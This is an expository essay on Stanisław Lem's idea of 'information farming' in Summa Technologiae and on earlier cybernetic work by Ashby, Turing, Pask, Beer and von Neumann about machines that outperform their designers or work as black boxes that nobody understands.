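# Stanisław Lem's information farming, and machines that work without anyone knowing how

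## Lem, cybernetics and the problem of too much science

Information farming is a proposal to breed scientific knowledge instead of working it out. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem suggested in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) that pieces of information might evolve into theories by varying and competing, roughly as living things do, without a scientist doing the thinking. He also claimed that engineers would some day build machines that worked although nobody, including the builders, knew how. Lem took the tools for both ideas from cybernetics, a science of control and communication that flourished between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s. He turned to it because he feared that science would soon need more scientists than there were people.

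Readers abroad know Lem (1921–2006) best for *Solaris* (1961), a novel in which scientists study a living ocean and fail to understand it. He grew up in Lwów, then a Polish city and now Lviv in Ukraine, and his Jewish family lived through the German occupation on false papers. After the war they moved to Kraków, where he continued his medical degree but skipped the last examinations because new graduates were liable to end up as army doctors. He wanted to do science, and in his spare time he had written a theory of how the brain works. He took it to Mieczysław Choynowski, who ran a seminar on the study of science for junior staff of the Jagiellonian University.

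Choynowski harshly criticized Lem's theory but kept him on. Lem's biographer Wojciech Orliński says on a Culture.pl podcast that Choynowski sent Lem away until he could read English, and that Lem was back in about a week, which Orliński admits he finds hard to believe. Lem remembered learning more slowly. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, quotes him on the books that Choynowski had begged from institutions in Canada and the United States, and on reading *Cybernetics*, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, with a dictionary, like Champollion deciphering hieroglyphs. Orliński instead names Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which came out in 1950. Ziemian (2025), in *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema*, dates Lem's time in the seminar to 1948–1950, after which it closed, so Lem's version fits the dates better. His post there, junior assistant according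 to the Polish education site ZPE, gave him access to foreign work on cybernetics and information theory that hardly anyone else in the Eastern bloc could get.

People also could not discuss cybernetics freely. A philosophical dictionary published in Warsaw in 1955 defined it as "a reactionary pseudoscience", and Majewski cites Lem's recollection that a panel of scholars accused him of smuggling the subject into one of his novels for teenagers under an invented name. The official line reversed after 1956. Lem published *Dialogues*, his first book on cybernetics, in 1957, and *Summa* when enthusiasm for the field was near its height. He later became less enthusiastic and, as Ziemian notes, wrote in a preface of December 1971 that cybernetics had real achievements but had failed to unite the sciences with the humanities. The computer had not become a person's equal partner, he wrote, but in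 many places people could no longer do without it.

*Summa Technologiae* is hard to classify. Its title plays on Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, and its eight chapters range from civilisations on other planets through machine intelligence and artificial realities to the redesign of the human body. Majewski describes it as an informal essay grown to hundreds of pages, with few references, in which Lem never defines his main terms. The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, who reviewed it in November 1964, complained that Lem had melted solid information and fantasy into one alloy, and called him a "brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy". Lem protested that he was no more an ideologist of technology than a man in a dinghy at sea is an ideologist of oars. But Kołakowski had a point about Lem mixing the two. Lem moves from published statistics to thought experiments with little change of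 tone, so readers have to keep track of which is which. Sometimes he tells them, as when he warns before discussing remedies for the crisis in science that "everything we shall be talking about is pure fiction". The first complete English translation, by Joanna Zylinska, appeared in 2013.

### The vocabulary of cybernetics

Wiener took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek for helmsman. During the war he and the engineer Julian Bigelow had worked on anti-aircraft fire. A shell takes time to climb, so the gun has to point at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. They wanted guns that corrected their aim based on their own results. This is an example of feedback, in which part of a system's output returns to it as input. Negative feedback counters a deviation, as when a thermostat cuts the heating in a room that has got too warm. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, as when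 a growing rabbit population produces more young and so grows faster.

Even corrective feedback can go wrong if a mechanism reacts too strongly. It overshoots, corrects and overshoots further, which engineers call hunting, and it may shake itself to pieces. Ziemian retells how Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness looked like this, and he pointed them to intention tremor, in which a patient's hand shakes as it reaches for something. The similarity suggested that one theory might explain both the gun and the hand.

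A regulator is a device that keeps some quantity within bounds by reacting to disturbances. A thermostat is one, and so is whatever holds a human body near 37 degrees. A homeostat is a regulator that reorganises itself to do this; the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the first in 1948. A black box is a device that someone knows only by which outputs follow which inputs. A passenger who presses 5 and arrives at the fifth floor treats the lift as a black box, which does no harm because a mechanic knows how the lift works. Lem was interested in black boxes whose workings nobody knows.

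The rest of his vocabulary is biological. Offspring vary, and the variants that do better leave more offspring, so a population comes to fit its surroundings without anyone planning it. Selection in general needs only a supply of variants and a test that some of them fail. In biology, the genotype is the set of instructions that parents pass on, and the phenotype, which selection tests, is the body and behaviour that grow from those instructions.

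Lem makes a riddle of the gap between the two. Tell an engineer about a device with eight trillion elements, its own energy centre and a hierarchy of regulators, and add that the formula which built it fits into a speck some thousandths of a millimetre in size. The engineer will call it impossible, and the answer to the riddle is the head of a human sperm cell. (Strictly, the sperm carries half the formula and the egg brings the other half, which does the riddle little damage.)

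Most artificial intelligence today runs on artificial neural networks, which consist of large numbers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. To train a network, a computer repeatedly runs it on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each strength slightly to reduce the error. This procedure, which people write, sets the strengths without anyone choosing them.

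### The megabyte bomb

Lem's worry starts from the growth in the number of journals and scientists. He writes that the number of scientific journals has doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century. He puts the total when he was writing at about a hundred thousand and expects a million by the year 2000. The number of scientists, he writes, doubles every ten years. At that rate, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. He adds that if American universities trained only physicists from then on, they would run out of people, including children and the elderly, by the end of the twenty-first century. He cites *Science since Babylon*, by the historian Derek de Solla Price, in a note as the research behind this.

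The figures do not all agree. A hundred thousand journals, doubling every fifteen years, would become a little over half a million by 2000. Doubling every ten years for fifty years multiplies the number of scientists by thirty-two, which would make everyone a scientist only if one person in thirty-two already was one, and in 1964 the share was far smaller. The dates are therefore shaky, but the argument is sound. A group that doubles every ten years must overtake a population that doubles more slowly, so its growth has to slow before that happens. Lem called this slowdown the one thing in his discussion that was not fiction, and put it thirty to seventy years off, or between 1994 and 2034.

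Lem uses cybernetics to explain why a bend would be a disaster. He treats science as a channel through which a civilisation receives information about the world, and any single channel can carry only so much. Recruiting scientists adds more channels in parallel. But the new scientists also find new information, which takes still more scientists to handle, so the process is a positive feedback loop. When there is no one left to recruit, information keeps arriving but the channel can no longer widen. Lem calls this the "information barrier", or the "megabyte bomb". He pictures researchers as a line of people advancing into ever wider ground. Until now, newcomers have kept the gaps between them constant, but from the barrier onwards the line gets thinner with every step.

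Lem imagines a sceptic who objects that science would still grow, though only as fast as the population, that scientists have always neglected some things, and that sensible planners could keep the important fields staffed. Lem replies that nobody knows which fields are important, because useful technology has nearly always come from research with no practical aim. His examples of lucky finds include penicillin and X-rays. He compares science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes, where buying every ticket wins every prize but buying half may win nothing.

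This arithmetic is wrong. Someone who buys half the tickets at random can expect about five hundred prizes and has practically no chance of winning nothing. The comparison works only if the prizes are clustered, so that giving up a whole field means losing every discovery in it, including those that neighbouring fields would have needed. Lem seems to have something like this in mind. He complains that rocket ballistics and atomic physics already draw so many experts that other subjects suffer, and he describes discoveries that become possible only after someone has studied a whole series of apparently unrelated phenomena.

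Lem considers the problem urgent because of energy. A civilisation can move from one fuel to the next only if it has already collected the necessary knowledge, and collecting it takes energy. He argues that if coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, people would probably not have reached atomic power in the middle of the twentieth. He grants that unused theory would sustain industry for another hundred years or so before the slowdown affected it.

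Two of Lem's figures imply a different problem, a fall in discoveries per scientist. He says the number of scientists doubles every ten years, but the number of discoveries doubles only every thirty. Over thirty years, eight times as many scientists make twice as many discoveries, so each makes a quarter as many as before. Lem mentions the dissertations in university archives that never led to a useful result, and concludes that the odds of discovery will fall further once recruitment slows. But by his own figures, discoveries per scientist were already falling while recruits were still plentiful. Recruiting more scientists would therefore be a poor solution on its own, which counts in favour of the stranger one he goes on to propose.

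### Defeat, draw and victory

Lem treats what follows as a game between Civilisation and Nature, with three possible results.

Defeat means that a civilisation can no longer study everything and has to choose. It closes some lines of research to staff the rest, then closes more. Lem calls the outcome speciation, since civilisations that made different choices would drift apart like species. One might cope with disturbances in its star but be helpless against an epidemic, while another might give up studying its own history. Because fields depend on each other, holding back physics also harms chemistry and medicine, and the choices become harder to undo the longer they stand. Lem expects personal freedom to shrink as well, until a state might have to limit births or people's choice of profession. He imagines centuries of ups and downs rather than collapse.

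In a draw, the civilisation stops trying to take in everything Nature offers and builds "a world within a world", an artificial reality that shields it from the surplus of information and supplies information of another kind. It goes on living and growing inside, where no outside observer can see it. Lem calls this encystment, and it would be one reason why astronomers find no trace of other civilisations, the subject of his previous chapter.

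Victory requires channels of unlimited capacity. Lem considers but rejects using an "army of artificial scientists" to make up for a shortage of human ones. It would add staff without changing how science is organised, and since the number of artificial scientists can't grow for ever either, it would only postpone the crisis.

Lem also objects to the idea of building an artificial human being. He says cybernetics is haunted by the homunculus, the little man that alchemists in medieval legend made in a vessel. Alchemists also wanted to turn mercury into gold. A nineteenth-century scientist would have told them this was impossible. A twentieth-century physicist knows it can be done but has no interest in doing it, because the methods that made it possible also led to nuclear energy, which is far more valuable and which no alchemist had imagined. Lem expects the same of an electronic copy of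 the human brain. On whether it will be possible, he writes, "Most certainly it will, but no one is going to do it." He sees more value in the ability to build systems of any degree of complexity, which need not resemble people, just as people learned to fly without flapping their arms.

The comparison with gold shows that a field's early goal can look irrelevant once the field matures. It gives weaker support to Lem's claim that nobody would want a machine able to stand in for people throughout a civilisation. He offers no argument for that claim, which is a guess about what people want. He dismisses the revolt of the machines just as quickly, as one of the old satanic myths, though he allows that sufficiently complicated machines might develop something like a personality, quite unlike ours, and bring dangers that nobody can yet imagine.

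That leaves two routes to victory. One is Ashby's "intelligence amplifier", a machine meant to multiply brainpower as a crane multiplies muscle. The other is to extract information "from Nature directly", without using a brain, human or electronic. Lem's evidence that this is possible is heredity. Over the course of evolution, information about how to survive has accumulated in genes without passing through any mind. He already likens research to mutation, since only a few of a great many trials are worth keeping. An "information farm" would do deliberately for scientific knowledge what evolution did for bodies. He admits that this sounds like make-believe and calls it "highly hypothetical", but he considers it the only idea that could break through the barrier for good.

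In the Polish table of contents, reproduced by the bookseller Woblink, the section on information farming is titled "Hodowla informacji". Poles use *hodowla* for raising cattle, breeding dogs and growing bacteria in a dish, so "information breeding" or "information cultivation" would be as faithful a translation as Zylinska's "information farming". English speakers associate farming with a harvest, but *hodowla* also brings to mind a breeder, who chooses which animals reproduce and may not know why the good ones are good.

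## Earlier machines meant to outdo their designers

The idea that a machine could produce more than its maker had put into it predates Lem. Cyberneticians had argued about it since the late 1940s, and several had settled on the method breeders use, in which a source produces variety, most of it useless, and a selector picks out what works.

### Ashby's chess-player

"Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" (1952), by Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, addresses the objection that nothing can come out of a machine that wasn't put into it. Descartes held that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. If so, a mediocre chess player can't build a machine that plays well, because the machine could get its skill only from him. By outplaying, Ashby meant more than winning, since a machine may beat its designer just by examining more moves. He had therefore proposed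 in 1948 that if the designer can see only three moves ahead, the machine should be limited to three as well, so that it has to win by judging positions better than he does.

Ashby thought a machine could outplay its designer at chess if it had a source of variety that the designer did not control, such as a Geiger counter, whose clicks come at random. Suppose the clicks set how much weight the machine gives to a knight, a bishop or control of the centre. The machine plays a long series of games with different settings, drops the settings that lose and keeps the ones that win. The designer has to supply the rules of chess and a way to tell a win from a loss, which any beginner can do, but he doesn't need to know how much a knight or a bishop is worth. After enough games the machine may play with settings that he would never have chosen, and they may be better than his.

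This is consistent with Descartes's principle, because the causes of the machine's skill include the random clicks and the results of all those games as well as the designer. The objection wrongly treats the designer as the only cause.

In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), Ashby extended the argument from chess to thinking in general. He observed that most problems require picking the right item out of a set, such as a chess move, a word in a crossword or a value for *x*. So perhaps what people call intelligence is the power to select well.

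Variety, on this view, is very easy to produce. Ashby treated the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 as a message of thirteen symbols. If each symbol could be any of fifty, there are 50¹³ possible messages, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary digits are enough to specify one. A gas molecule turns left or right when it hits another, and each turn can count as a binary digit. He calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, but they produce everything else as well. A doodling child might also write the equation, but would just as readily write that the sum equals 2. Ashby remarked that learning mathematics makes the child less productive, because it stops the other doodles.

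The user of Ashby's amplifier would select the conditions that a solution had to meet, and the machine would make the much larger selection of the solution itself. Ashby's example was a country's economy. The user might ask for fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would keep changing the arrangements until all the conditions held, and the user would not need to know beforehand of an arrangement that worked.

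This saves thought, but the result depends heavily on the conditions. A country could meet all three of Ashby's conditions and still be a terrible place to live. Ashby knew that a self-correcting system cannot protect itself from harm it does not register. Elsewhere he gave the example of a seven-year-old girl born unable to feel pain. At a year old she had broken and dislocated an arm without complaint, and her mother sometimes smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. She was able to move away from the stove, but she felt no pain to prompt her.

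### Why selection has to go by parts

The 1952 argument shows that a machine could outplay its designer, but not how long this would take. Ashby's own homeostat made clear that random search can be hopelessly slow. It had four units, each with a swinging magnet, and each magnet's position influenced the others through electric currents. When a magnet swung too far, a switch in its unit changed the connections by stepping to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switches stopped stepping once all the magnets stayed near the middle. Four switches with 25 settings each allow 390,625 combinations, and in one published trial the homeostat found a stable one on the fourth attempt. But a brain has billions of cells, and Ashby wanted to know what would happen in a homeostat with far more units.

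He worked it out for a system of 1,000 parts, each with a probability of 1/2 of coming right in any given second. Suppose first that all of them have to come right in the same second. The probability of this is (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. Now let the parts settle one after another, each staying put once it is right. A part takes two seconds on average, so the whole system takes 2,000 seconds, a little over half an hour. If all the parts try at once and each keeps its success, about 500 settle in the first second, 250 in the next and 125 in the one after. After ten seconds roughly one is left, and the average wait for the last of them is about eleven seconds. (Ashby's own figures in 1952 were eight minutes for settling in turn and half a second for settling in parallel, which don't follow from his assumptions. Next to 10²⁹¹ centuries the slips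 hardly matter.)

Ashby also imagined someone by a road who wants to see number plates ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. About ten billion cars must pass before ten in a row show these digits in order, but only about a hundred if other cars may come in between. Crystals can form for the same reason. The smallest visible crystal contains billions of molecules and would never form if they all had to arrive in the right places at once, but each molecule can join those already there.

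This is the best reason to take breeding seriously as a way of making complicated things, but it depends on two conditions that are easy to overlook. One is a test that can detect partial success. Guessing Ashby's equation by waiting for all 73 binary digits to come right together would take about 2⁷³ tries. If a helper said "right" or "wrong" to each digit separately, 73 answers would be enough, but the helper would have to know the equation already. Testing whether the equation is true can't replace the helper, because getting half the symbols right doesn't make an equation half true. In chess, however, a slightly better value for the knight wins slightly more games, so a machine can improve a little at a time without anyone knowing the best values.

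The parts must also be independent of one another, at least for a while. Ashby wrote that a learner who can only just keep a car in the middle of the road may find that trying to change gear sends it towards the pavement. In the homeostat, every part affected every other, so after adapting to one environment and then to another, it usually had to start from scratch when the first came back. Yet a thousand parts with no influence on one another at all could not do anything complicated together. Ashby's solution was to keep most of the variables in a large system constant most of the time. He showed that the difficulty of stabilising such a system depends on how many variables are active at once, so a system of a thousand variables, with ten active on average, is about as hard to stabilise as a system of ten. His result does not show how to build a system that divides up this way, and some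 problems may not divide up at all.

### Turing's ignorant teacher

The designer of Ashby's chess-player may end up with a machine whose play he can't explain. Two years earlier, the English mathematician Alan Turing had said much the same about machines that learn, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wanted a computer that could pass for a human being in a typed conversation. He estimated that sixty people, working at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, would need fifty years to write the program by hand, provided that they discarded none of their work. He proposed a quicker method, which was to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it.

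Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to the hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Turing still recommended a random element, because he saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and a systematic search may first have to work through an enormous stretch without solutions.

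Turing's machine would learn partly from rewards and punishments. He noticed that if the teacher has no other way of communicating, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit a great many times. Under the same limit, conveying Ashby's equation would take at least 73 rewards or punishments. Turing therefore wanted other ways to communicate with the machine too, such as orders in a symbolic language.

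Then comes the remark that anticipates Lem. The teacher of a learning machine, Turing wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. He used the contrast against the view that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do, a view that goes back to Ada Lovelace's notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. (He pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace herself had not written "only".)

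Turing claimed that teaching would often go ahead without the teacher knowing what was going on inside the machine, not that the teacher could never find out. He expected this ignorance to be greatest late in the education of a machine that had started from a well-tried design. The teacher might know very well how the original child machine worked and still not know how the machine worked after its education.

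The same paper describes a small program that Turing had put on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict a new one. He had written the program and could have explained every step, but it was a black box to everyone else. A learning machine may be a black box even to its own teacher. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing grants that engineers who proceed largely by experiment may build a machine that works and be unable to describe satisfactorily how it does so.

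### Pask's ear

Ashby's chess-player and Turing's child machine were mostly plans, although Turing had taught a simple version a few things by a method he called too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. The English cybernetician Gordon Pask (1928–1996) went further and grew a device in a dish, but he began with more ordinary hardware. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, by Bird and Di Paolo, describes his keyboard trainer SAKI, which taught people to punch data cards. For each item in an exercise, SAKI stored an electric charge, which was larger if the trainee had found the right key faster. It gave more time and brighter prompts for the items that caused trouble. By a conservative estimate it cut training time by 30 to 50 per cent. SAKI adapted to trainees without a theory of them. But Pask had chosen every component, including the keys through which it received information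 about them, and he wanted a machine that would develop its own senses.

For this he put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current between them. Threads of metallic iron grew where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the liquid around it, so it attracts more current and grows further, while a thread that carries no current tends to dissolve in the acid. The threads competed for current because the total was limited. Slender branches sprouted in many directions, which provided variety, and the current selected among them, since most got too little of it and dissolved. This also met Ashby's demand for success by stages, because new threads grew from those that had lasted.

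The dish had a kind of memory. When Pask redistributed the current, a new network slowly formed, and when he restored the old distribution, the old network tended to grow back. The longer the old network had been stable, the faster it returned. Threads also grew over barriers he put in their way. When he and his friend Stafford Beer cut out sections of thread, the threads regrew.

One night in 1956 or 1957 the two men wondered whether the dish could adapt to something it had not been built for, and Pask suggested sound. They measured its electrical response to sound and rewarded a response with extra current, which allowed more thread to grow. They did not specify what shape the growth should take. Towards dawn they hung a microphone out of an upstairs window to pick up the traffic in Baker Street. Pask, who was watching the dish, announced, "It's growing an ear."

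This story rests on what Beer remembered in 2001, more than forty years later. He could not recall exactly how they had set up the reward, and he was leaning out of the window at the time, so his account of the ear is mainly what Pask said. There is better evidence for the experiments that followed, which Pask himself described in 1959. He first grew a network that responded to a tone of 50 hertz, a low hum, and then trained it further until it could tell 50 hertz from 100. By his account, the training took about half a day, and the network learned to distinguish the two tones faster than it had learned to respond to sound. The ear was a gap in the threads containing fine fibres that resonated with the tone. He also reported growing networks that responded to magnetism and to acidity.

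There is a contemporary account of the ear, but it comes from the inventor, and responding to two tones is far short of hearing. The ear does fit the recipe well. Pask decided that the dish should respond to sound and how it would be rewarded for doing so, and he left the sensor to the chemistry. He said the dish differed from a computer because a computer consists of known parts, while the threads were building material whose function nobody had fixed beforehand. Bird later studied a circuit that had evolved into a radio receiver without anyone asking for one. Once the ear existed, Pask could look into the dish and say roughly how it worked, so a designer may still be able to understand a part he didn't plan.

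### Beer's water fleas

Beer wanted to use such a thing to run a factory. While doing operational research at United Steel in Sheffield, he planned an automatic factory with a kind of brain. One machine would summarise reports from the plant and its surroundings, another would turn decisions into instructions, and a regulator between them, modelled on the homeostat, would keep reorganising itself until the company and its environment suited each other. At Templeborough, a mill that made steel rods, his team got as far as reducing the state of the business to twelve figures, measured daily. The managers had to act as the regulator because Beer had nothing else that could do the job.

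Ashby had argued that a regulator needs at least as many different states as there are disturbances for it to deal with, a principle known as the law of requisite variety. A steel company faces more kinds of trouble than any engineer can list in advance, so Beer did not want to design its regulator. He thought a circuit built from a blueprint would have too few states. Living things already have an enormous number. In *The Natural History of Networks*, Pask (1960) likewise counted a marsh and a colony of micro-organisms among self-organising networks, and advised anyone who hoped to use one to look at it as a natural historian would.

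Beer considered using rats, pigeons and, with Pask, social insects, but did no experiments with them. He experimented instead with *Daphnia*, a water flea about the size of a pinhead. According to Bird and Di Paolo, he put iron filings into the tank, the animals ate them, and he could then influence the colony with electromagnets and read its reaction from changes in the tank's electrical properties. This looked promising at first, but the water fleas did not eat all of the iron, and the tiny magnets left in the water eventually disrupted the colony. Next he tried *Euglena*, a single-celled organism that swims towards light, or away from it if the light is too strong. He kept millions of them in a tank, with a lamp for input and a light sensor for output, and found that they had "a distressing tendency to lie doggo". Finally he filled a large tank with samples from ponds, including a leech,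 and in 1962 he reported that he still tinkered with it from time to time in the middle of the night.

No pond ever controlled a factory. Beer blamed practical difficulties, and there were many, but his design also seems to have had a more basic problem. His tanks had plenty of variety but no way to select the responses that helped the steel mill. In Pask's dish, a useful response brought more current, which grew more thread. The water fleas in Beer's tanks didn't benefit when the Templeborough mill did well, so a colony could settle into a state that suited it but was of no use to the mill.

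Beer understood what he would give up if he succeeded. At a conference in 1960, he said that one of Pask's dishes might in effect be solving a huge problem in matrix algebra for about ten cents, and that the only trouble was that nobody would know the answer. He did not mind, telling the audience, "What you do want is to use this answer." This makes sense for a regulator whose results someone can check, as a mill's owners can check its profits. Beer never had a tank that controlled anything, so he could not test the idea.

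In *Summa*, Lem describes a version of these experiments in which the regulator is a culture of ciliates, single-celled creatures that swim by beating tiny hairs, that have eaten iron. Beer published his report in 1962, two years before Lem's book, and the idea is so peculiar that Lem almost certainly got it from Beer, directly or through someone else's summary. But the ciliates match none of the organisms Beer used. The ones that ate iron were crustaceans, and the single-celled *Euglena* swims with a whip-like tail and was controlled with a lamp. Lem, or whoever he had read, seems to have combined the two experiments, neither of which produced a culture that regulated anything.

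## Lem's argument that nobody need know how a machine works

Lem makes his case for machines that nobody understands in two short sections of *Summa*, "The Intelligence Amplifier" and "The Black Box". He starts from Ashby's amplifier and takes the comparison with muscle power literally. A machine can make a worker a hundred times as strong. An ordinary person scores about 100 on an intelligence test, so an equally powerful amplifier of the mind would score 10,000. That score is meaningless, because the tests compare people with one another and nobody scores 10,000. Lem only needs the machine to be cleverer than its builder, but even this is difficult because engineers work from plans. He thinks the plan for a thinking machine would set the limit of its intelligence in advance, and that an engineer could no more exceed that limit than lift himself by his own hair.

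Lem's way out is to give up the plan. His argument is spread over several pages of examples, but it comes to this:

1. A machine that follows a plan written in advance can be no more intelligent than the person who wrote the plan.
2. A builder who wants a more intelligent machine must therefore do without such a plan.
3. This is possible, because nature produced brains and bodies without planning them.
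4. People use their brains and bodies without knowing how they work.
5. So a builder may aim for results alone, and nobody need know how the machine produces them.

Lem calls such a plan an "algorithm", meaning that it sets out every step in advance and lets people predict what the system will do. He says an engineer builds a bridge twice, once on paper and once in steel. The paper version can be wrong, and the bridge may collapse under a load the designer never considered, but the engineer knows what to expect at each stage, whereas Lem's black box has no such plan.

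Lem's claim that a plan caps the machine's intelligence is too strong. Ashby's chess-player follows a plan, but the plan leaves the machine to find out the value of a knight. The claim holds only for plans that settle every judgement the machine will ever make. Lem's conclusion still stands, because a builder who plans only how the machine learns may not know how the finished machine works.

### The ditch, the centipede and the ciliates

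Lem compares the engineers of his day to someone who refuses to jump over a ditch until he has measured the local force of gravity and the strength of his muscles, and worked out what will happen in his cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. The unorthodox cybernetician just jumps, and if he lands on the other side, he has solved the problem. Lem believes that the jumper's nervous system carries out something equivalent to the calculation, but without symbols, and that other parts of the brain handle words and formulas. The jumper would have to translate the calculation into formulas to write it down, but he can jump without doing so. The amplifier should work in the same naive way. Lem writes that nobody will know how it does so, but "we will obtain the only thing that is of importance to us: results."

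There was a real case of this at the time. According to *The Science of the Unknowable*, Pickering's (2006) essay on Stafford Beer, Beer reported in 1962 a successful attempt to train young children through positive and negative feedback to solve simultaneous equations, without teaching them the mathematics. Anyone who knows a little algebra can check such answers by putting the numbers back into the equations.

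The jumper also finds out at once whether he has succeeded, and if he fails, he only gets wet. He inherited his reflexes from a long line of ancestors who survived similar jumps, whereas a newly built machine has no such record. So the example supports Lem's conclusion best where people can check results quickly and tolerate failures.

Lem also uses an old joke to show that a thing can do its job without knowing how. A centipede was asked how it remembered which leg to lift after the eighty-ninth. It thought about this, found no answer and starved because it could no longer walk. But the joke has no bearing on whether anybody else can know how the centipede walks. A zoologist could film it and describe its gait without disturbing it. Lem more or less grants this. He says that evolution hid nothing from people, but gave them no insight into their own brains because they could survive without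 it. If they now want that insight for their own purposes, he says, they will have to get it themselves.

Lem also presents his black box as the next step in a long development. People once understood both what a tool such as a hammer or a bow did and how it was put together. In an industrial society, the people who use a device seldom understand it. No living person understands every device in use, but Lem says that society as a whole does, since somebody knows the design of each one. Cybernetics could produce devices whose design nobody knows. This is a much bigger step than the earlier ones, because nobody would know how to repair a broken black box.

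The closest Lem comes to an existing black box is a culture of ciliates that have eaten iron. A changing magnetic field is the input and the ciliates' movement is the output. Nobody can diagram a ciliate as they would a machine, yet the builder has combined them into a system that responds to signals. Lem concludes that people can build working systems out of parts they don't understand. Beer had hoped for the same thing when he looked for a regulator he wouldn't have to design. But the ciliates only respond to a magnet, and Lem admits that he can't say what the device would be for. This is a difficulty for his argument that only results matter.

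Lem himself raises the best objection to the appeal to nature. Evolution took billions of years to produce its black boxes, and he thinks that repeating the process with technology would probably take at least hundreds of thousands of years. His reply is that engineers should look for regulators everywhere, in biochemistry, in living cells and in solid matter, and that they are already halfway there because they know the task has a solution. Calling that halfway is generous, because people can know that a thing is possible and have no idea how long it will take to find. Ashby's arithmetic on parts that settle one at a time would have been a better reply, because it gives a reason the search might be short.

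### Unnecessary or impossible

So far Lem has argued that knowing how the box works is unnecessary. He says explicitly that the designer will not know the mathematical function that links inputs to outputs, mainly because he doesn't need to, rather than because he couldn't find out. Within about a page, Lem makes a different claim, that brains, societies and the "very large black boxes" of the future have no algorithms, so nobody can know all their stages in advance. Two sections later, in "The Dangers of Electrocracy", he imagines a black box in charge of a whole economy and writes, "No one knows its algorithm—and no one can know it."

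Lem doesn't remark on the change, but it limits what people can do about a machine that worries them. If knowledge of the workings is merely unnecessary, they can pay someone to study the machine, and a government can require this before it goes into use. If the knowledge is impossible, they can only trust the machine or do without it. Lem may have taken the stronger claim from Beer, whose plans for a steel mill he discusses between the two. According to Pickering, Beer held that the brain, the firm and the economy were "exceedingly complex systems", which nobody could know completely even in principle, and which could always surprise people however much data they collected.

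Lem's main reason for the stronger claim is that the box works by probabilities, so it may act differently when the same situation recurs. By his definition, an algorithm must let people predict the system, so such a box has none. But computer scientists use the word more broadly, for any procedure that a machine can carry out step by step, including steps that involve chance. For example, a computer can estimate π by scattering random points over a square and counting how many land inside the largest circle that fits in it. The share of points inside the circle tends towards π/4. Two runs will give slightly different answers, but the programmer understands both runs completely. Lem mentions such techniques, called Monte Carlo methods, in his next chapter.

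A machine can also act differently in the same situation without any chance being involved. Pressing the button on a desk lamp turns the light on if it was off and off if it was on, because the switch stores the effect of the last press. Lem describes a machine with keys and lights on which the same key turns on a different light each time, in a fixed order that starts again only after a million presses. An observer who stops before then will call the machine chaotic, though every light is determined in advance. A black box that learns from its mistakes has a much larger memory than the lamp. But if it ran on an ordinary computer, someone who knew the learning rule and had a record of all its inputs, including any random numbers, could in principle work out its present state. Nobody could keep such a record for a tank of ciliates, so Lem's claim is more plausible for living regulators than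 for electronic ones.

Prediction is a poor test of whether someone knows how a thing works. Casino staff know how a roulette wheel works but can't predict where the ball will stop. Lem's example of a simple principle that describes a black box is "cats catch mice", which people have relied on for thousands of years without knowing anything about a cat's nerves.

The remaining possibility is that the box has an algorithm in the computer scientist's sense, but one too complex for anyone to write down in a form short enough for a person to use. That would be a good reason to say that nobody can know the algorithm, and a better reason than Lem gives.

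### When a thing is its own simplest description

The mathematician John von Neumann had raised this possibility in a 1948 talk, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He began with a result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised nerve cells, each of which either fires or stays silent. Such a network can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. In principle, then, anyone who can describe a behaviour this way can build a machine that has it.

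Von Neumann then considered what it would take to describe how people recognise shapes. A triangle has three straight sides, but people also see a triangle when the sides are curved, when parts of them are missing, or when there is only a patch of shading. Each case makes the description longer, and triangles are a tiny part of the likenesses people can see. He suggested that the only practical way to define visual likeness might be to list the connections in the part of the brain that handles vision. A real object might then "constitute the simplest description of itself". In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann estimated that this part of the brain contained about two billion switching elements.

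Von Neumann also overstated in these lectures how far logic supported him. He attributed to Kurt Gödel a theorem that the description of an object belongs to a higher logical type than the object and is infinitely longer. Burks knew of no such theorem and wrote to Gödel, who could only guess at what von Neumann had meant. Gödel had proved that nobody can define truth for the sentences of a language within that language, so in some cases people need more abstract terms to describe what a mechanism does than to describe the mechanism. But this "implies nothing as to the number of symbols necessary", Gödel wrote, and the description with the more abstract terms may well be the shorter one.

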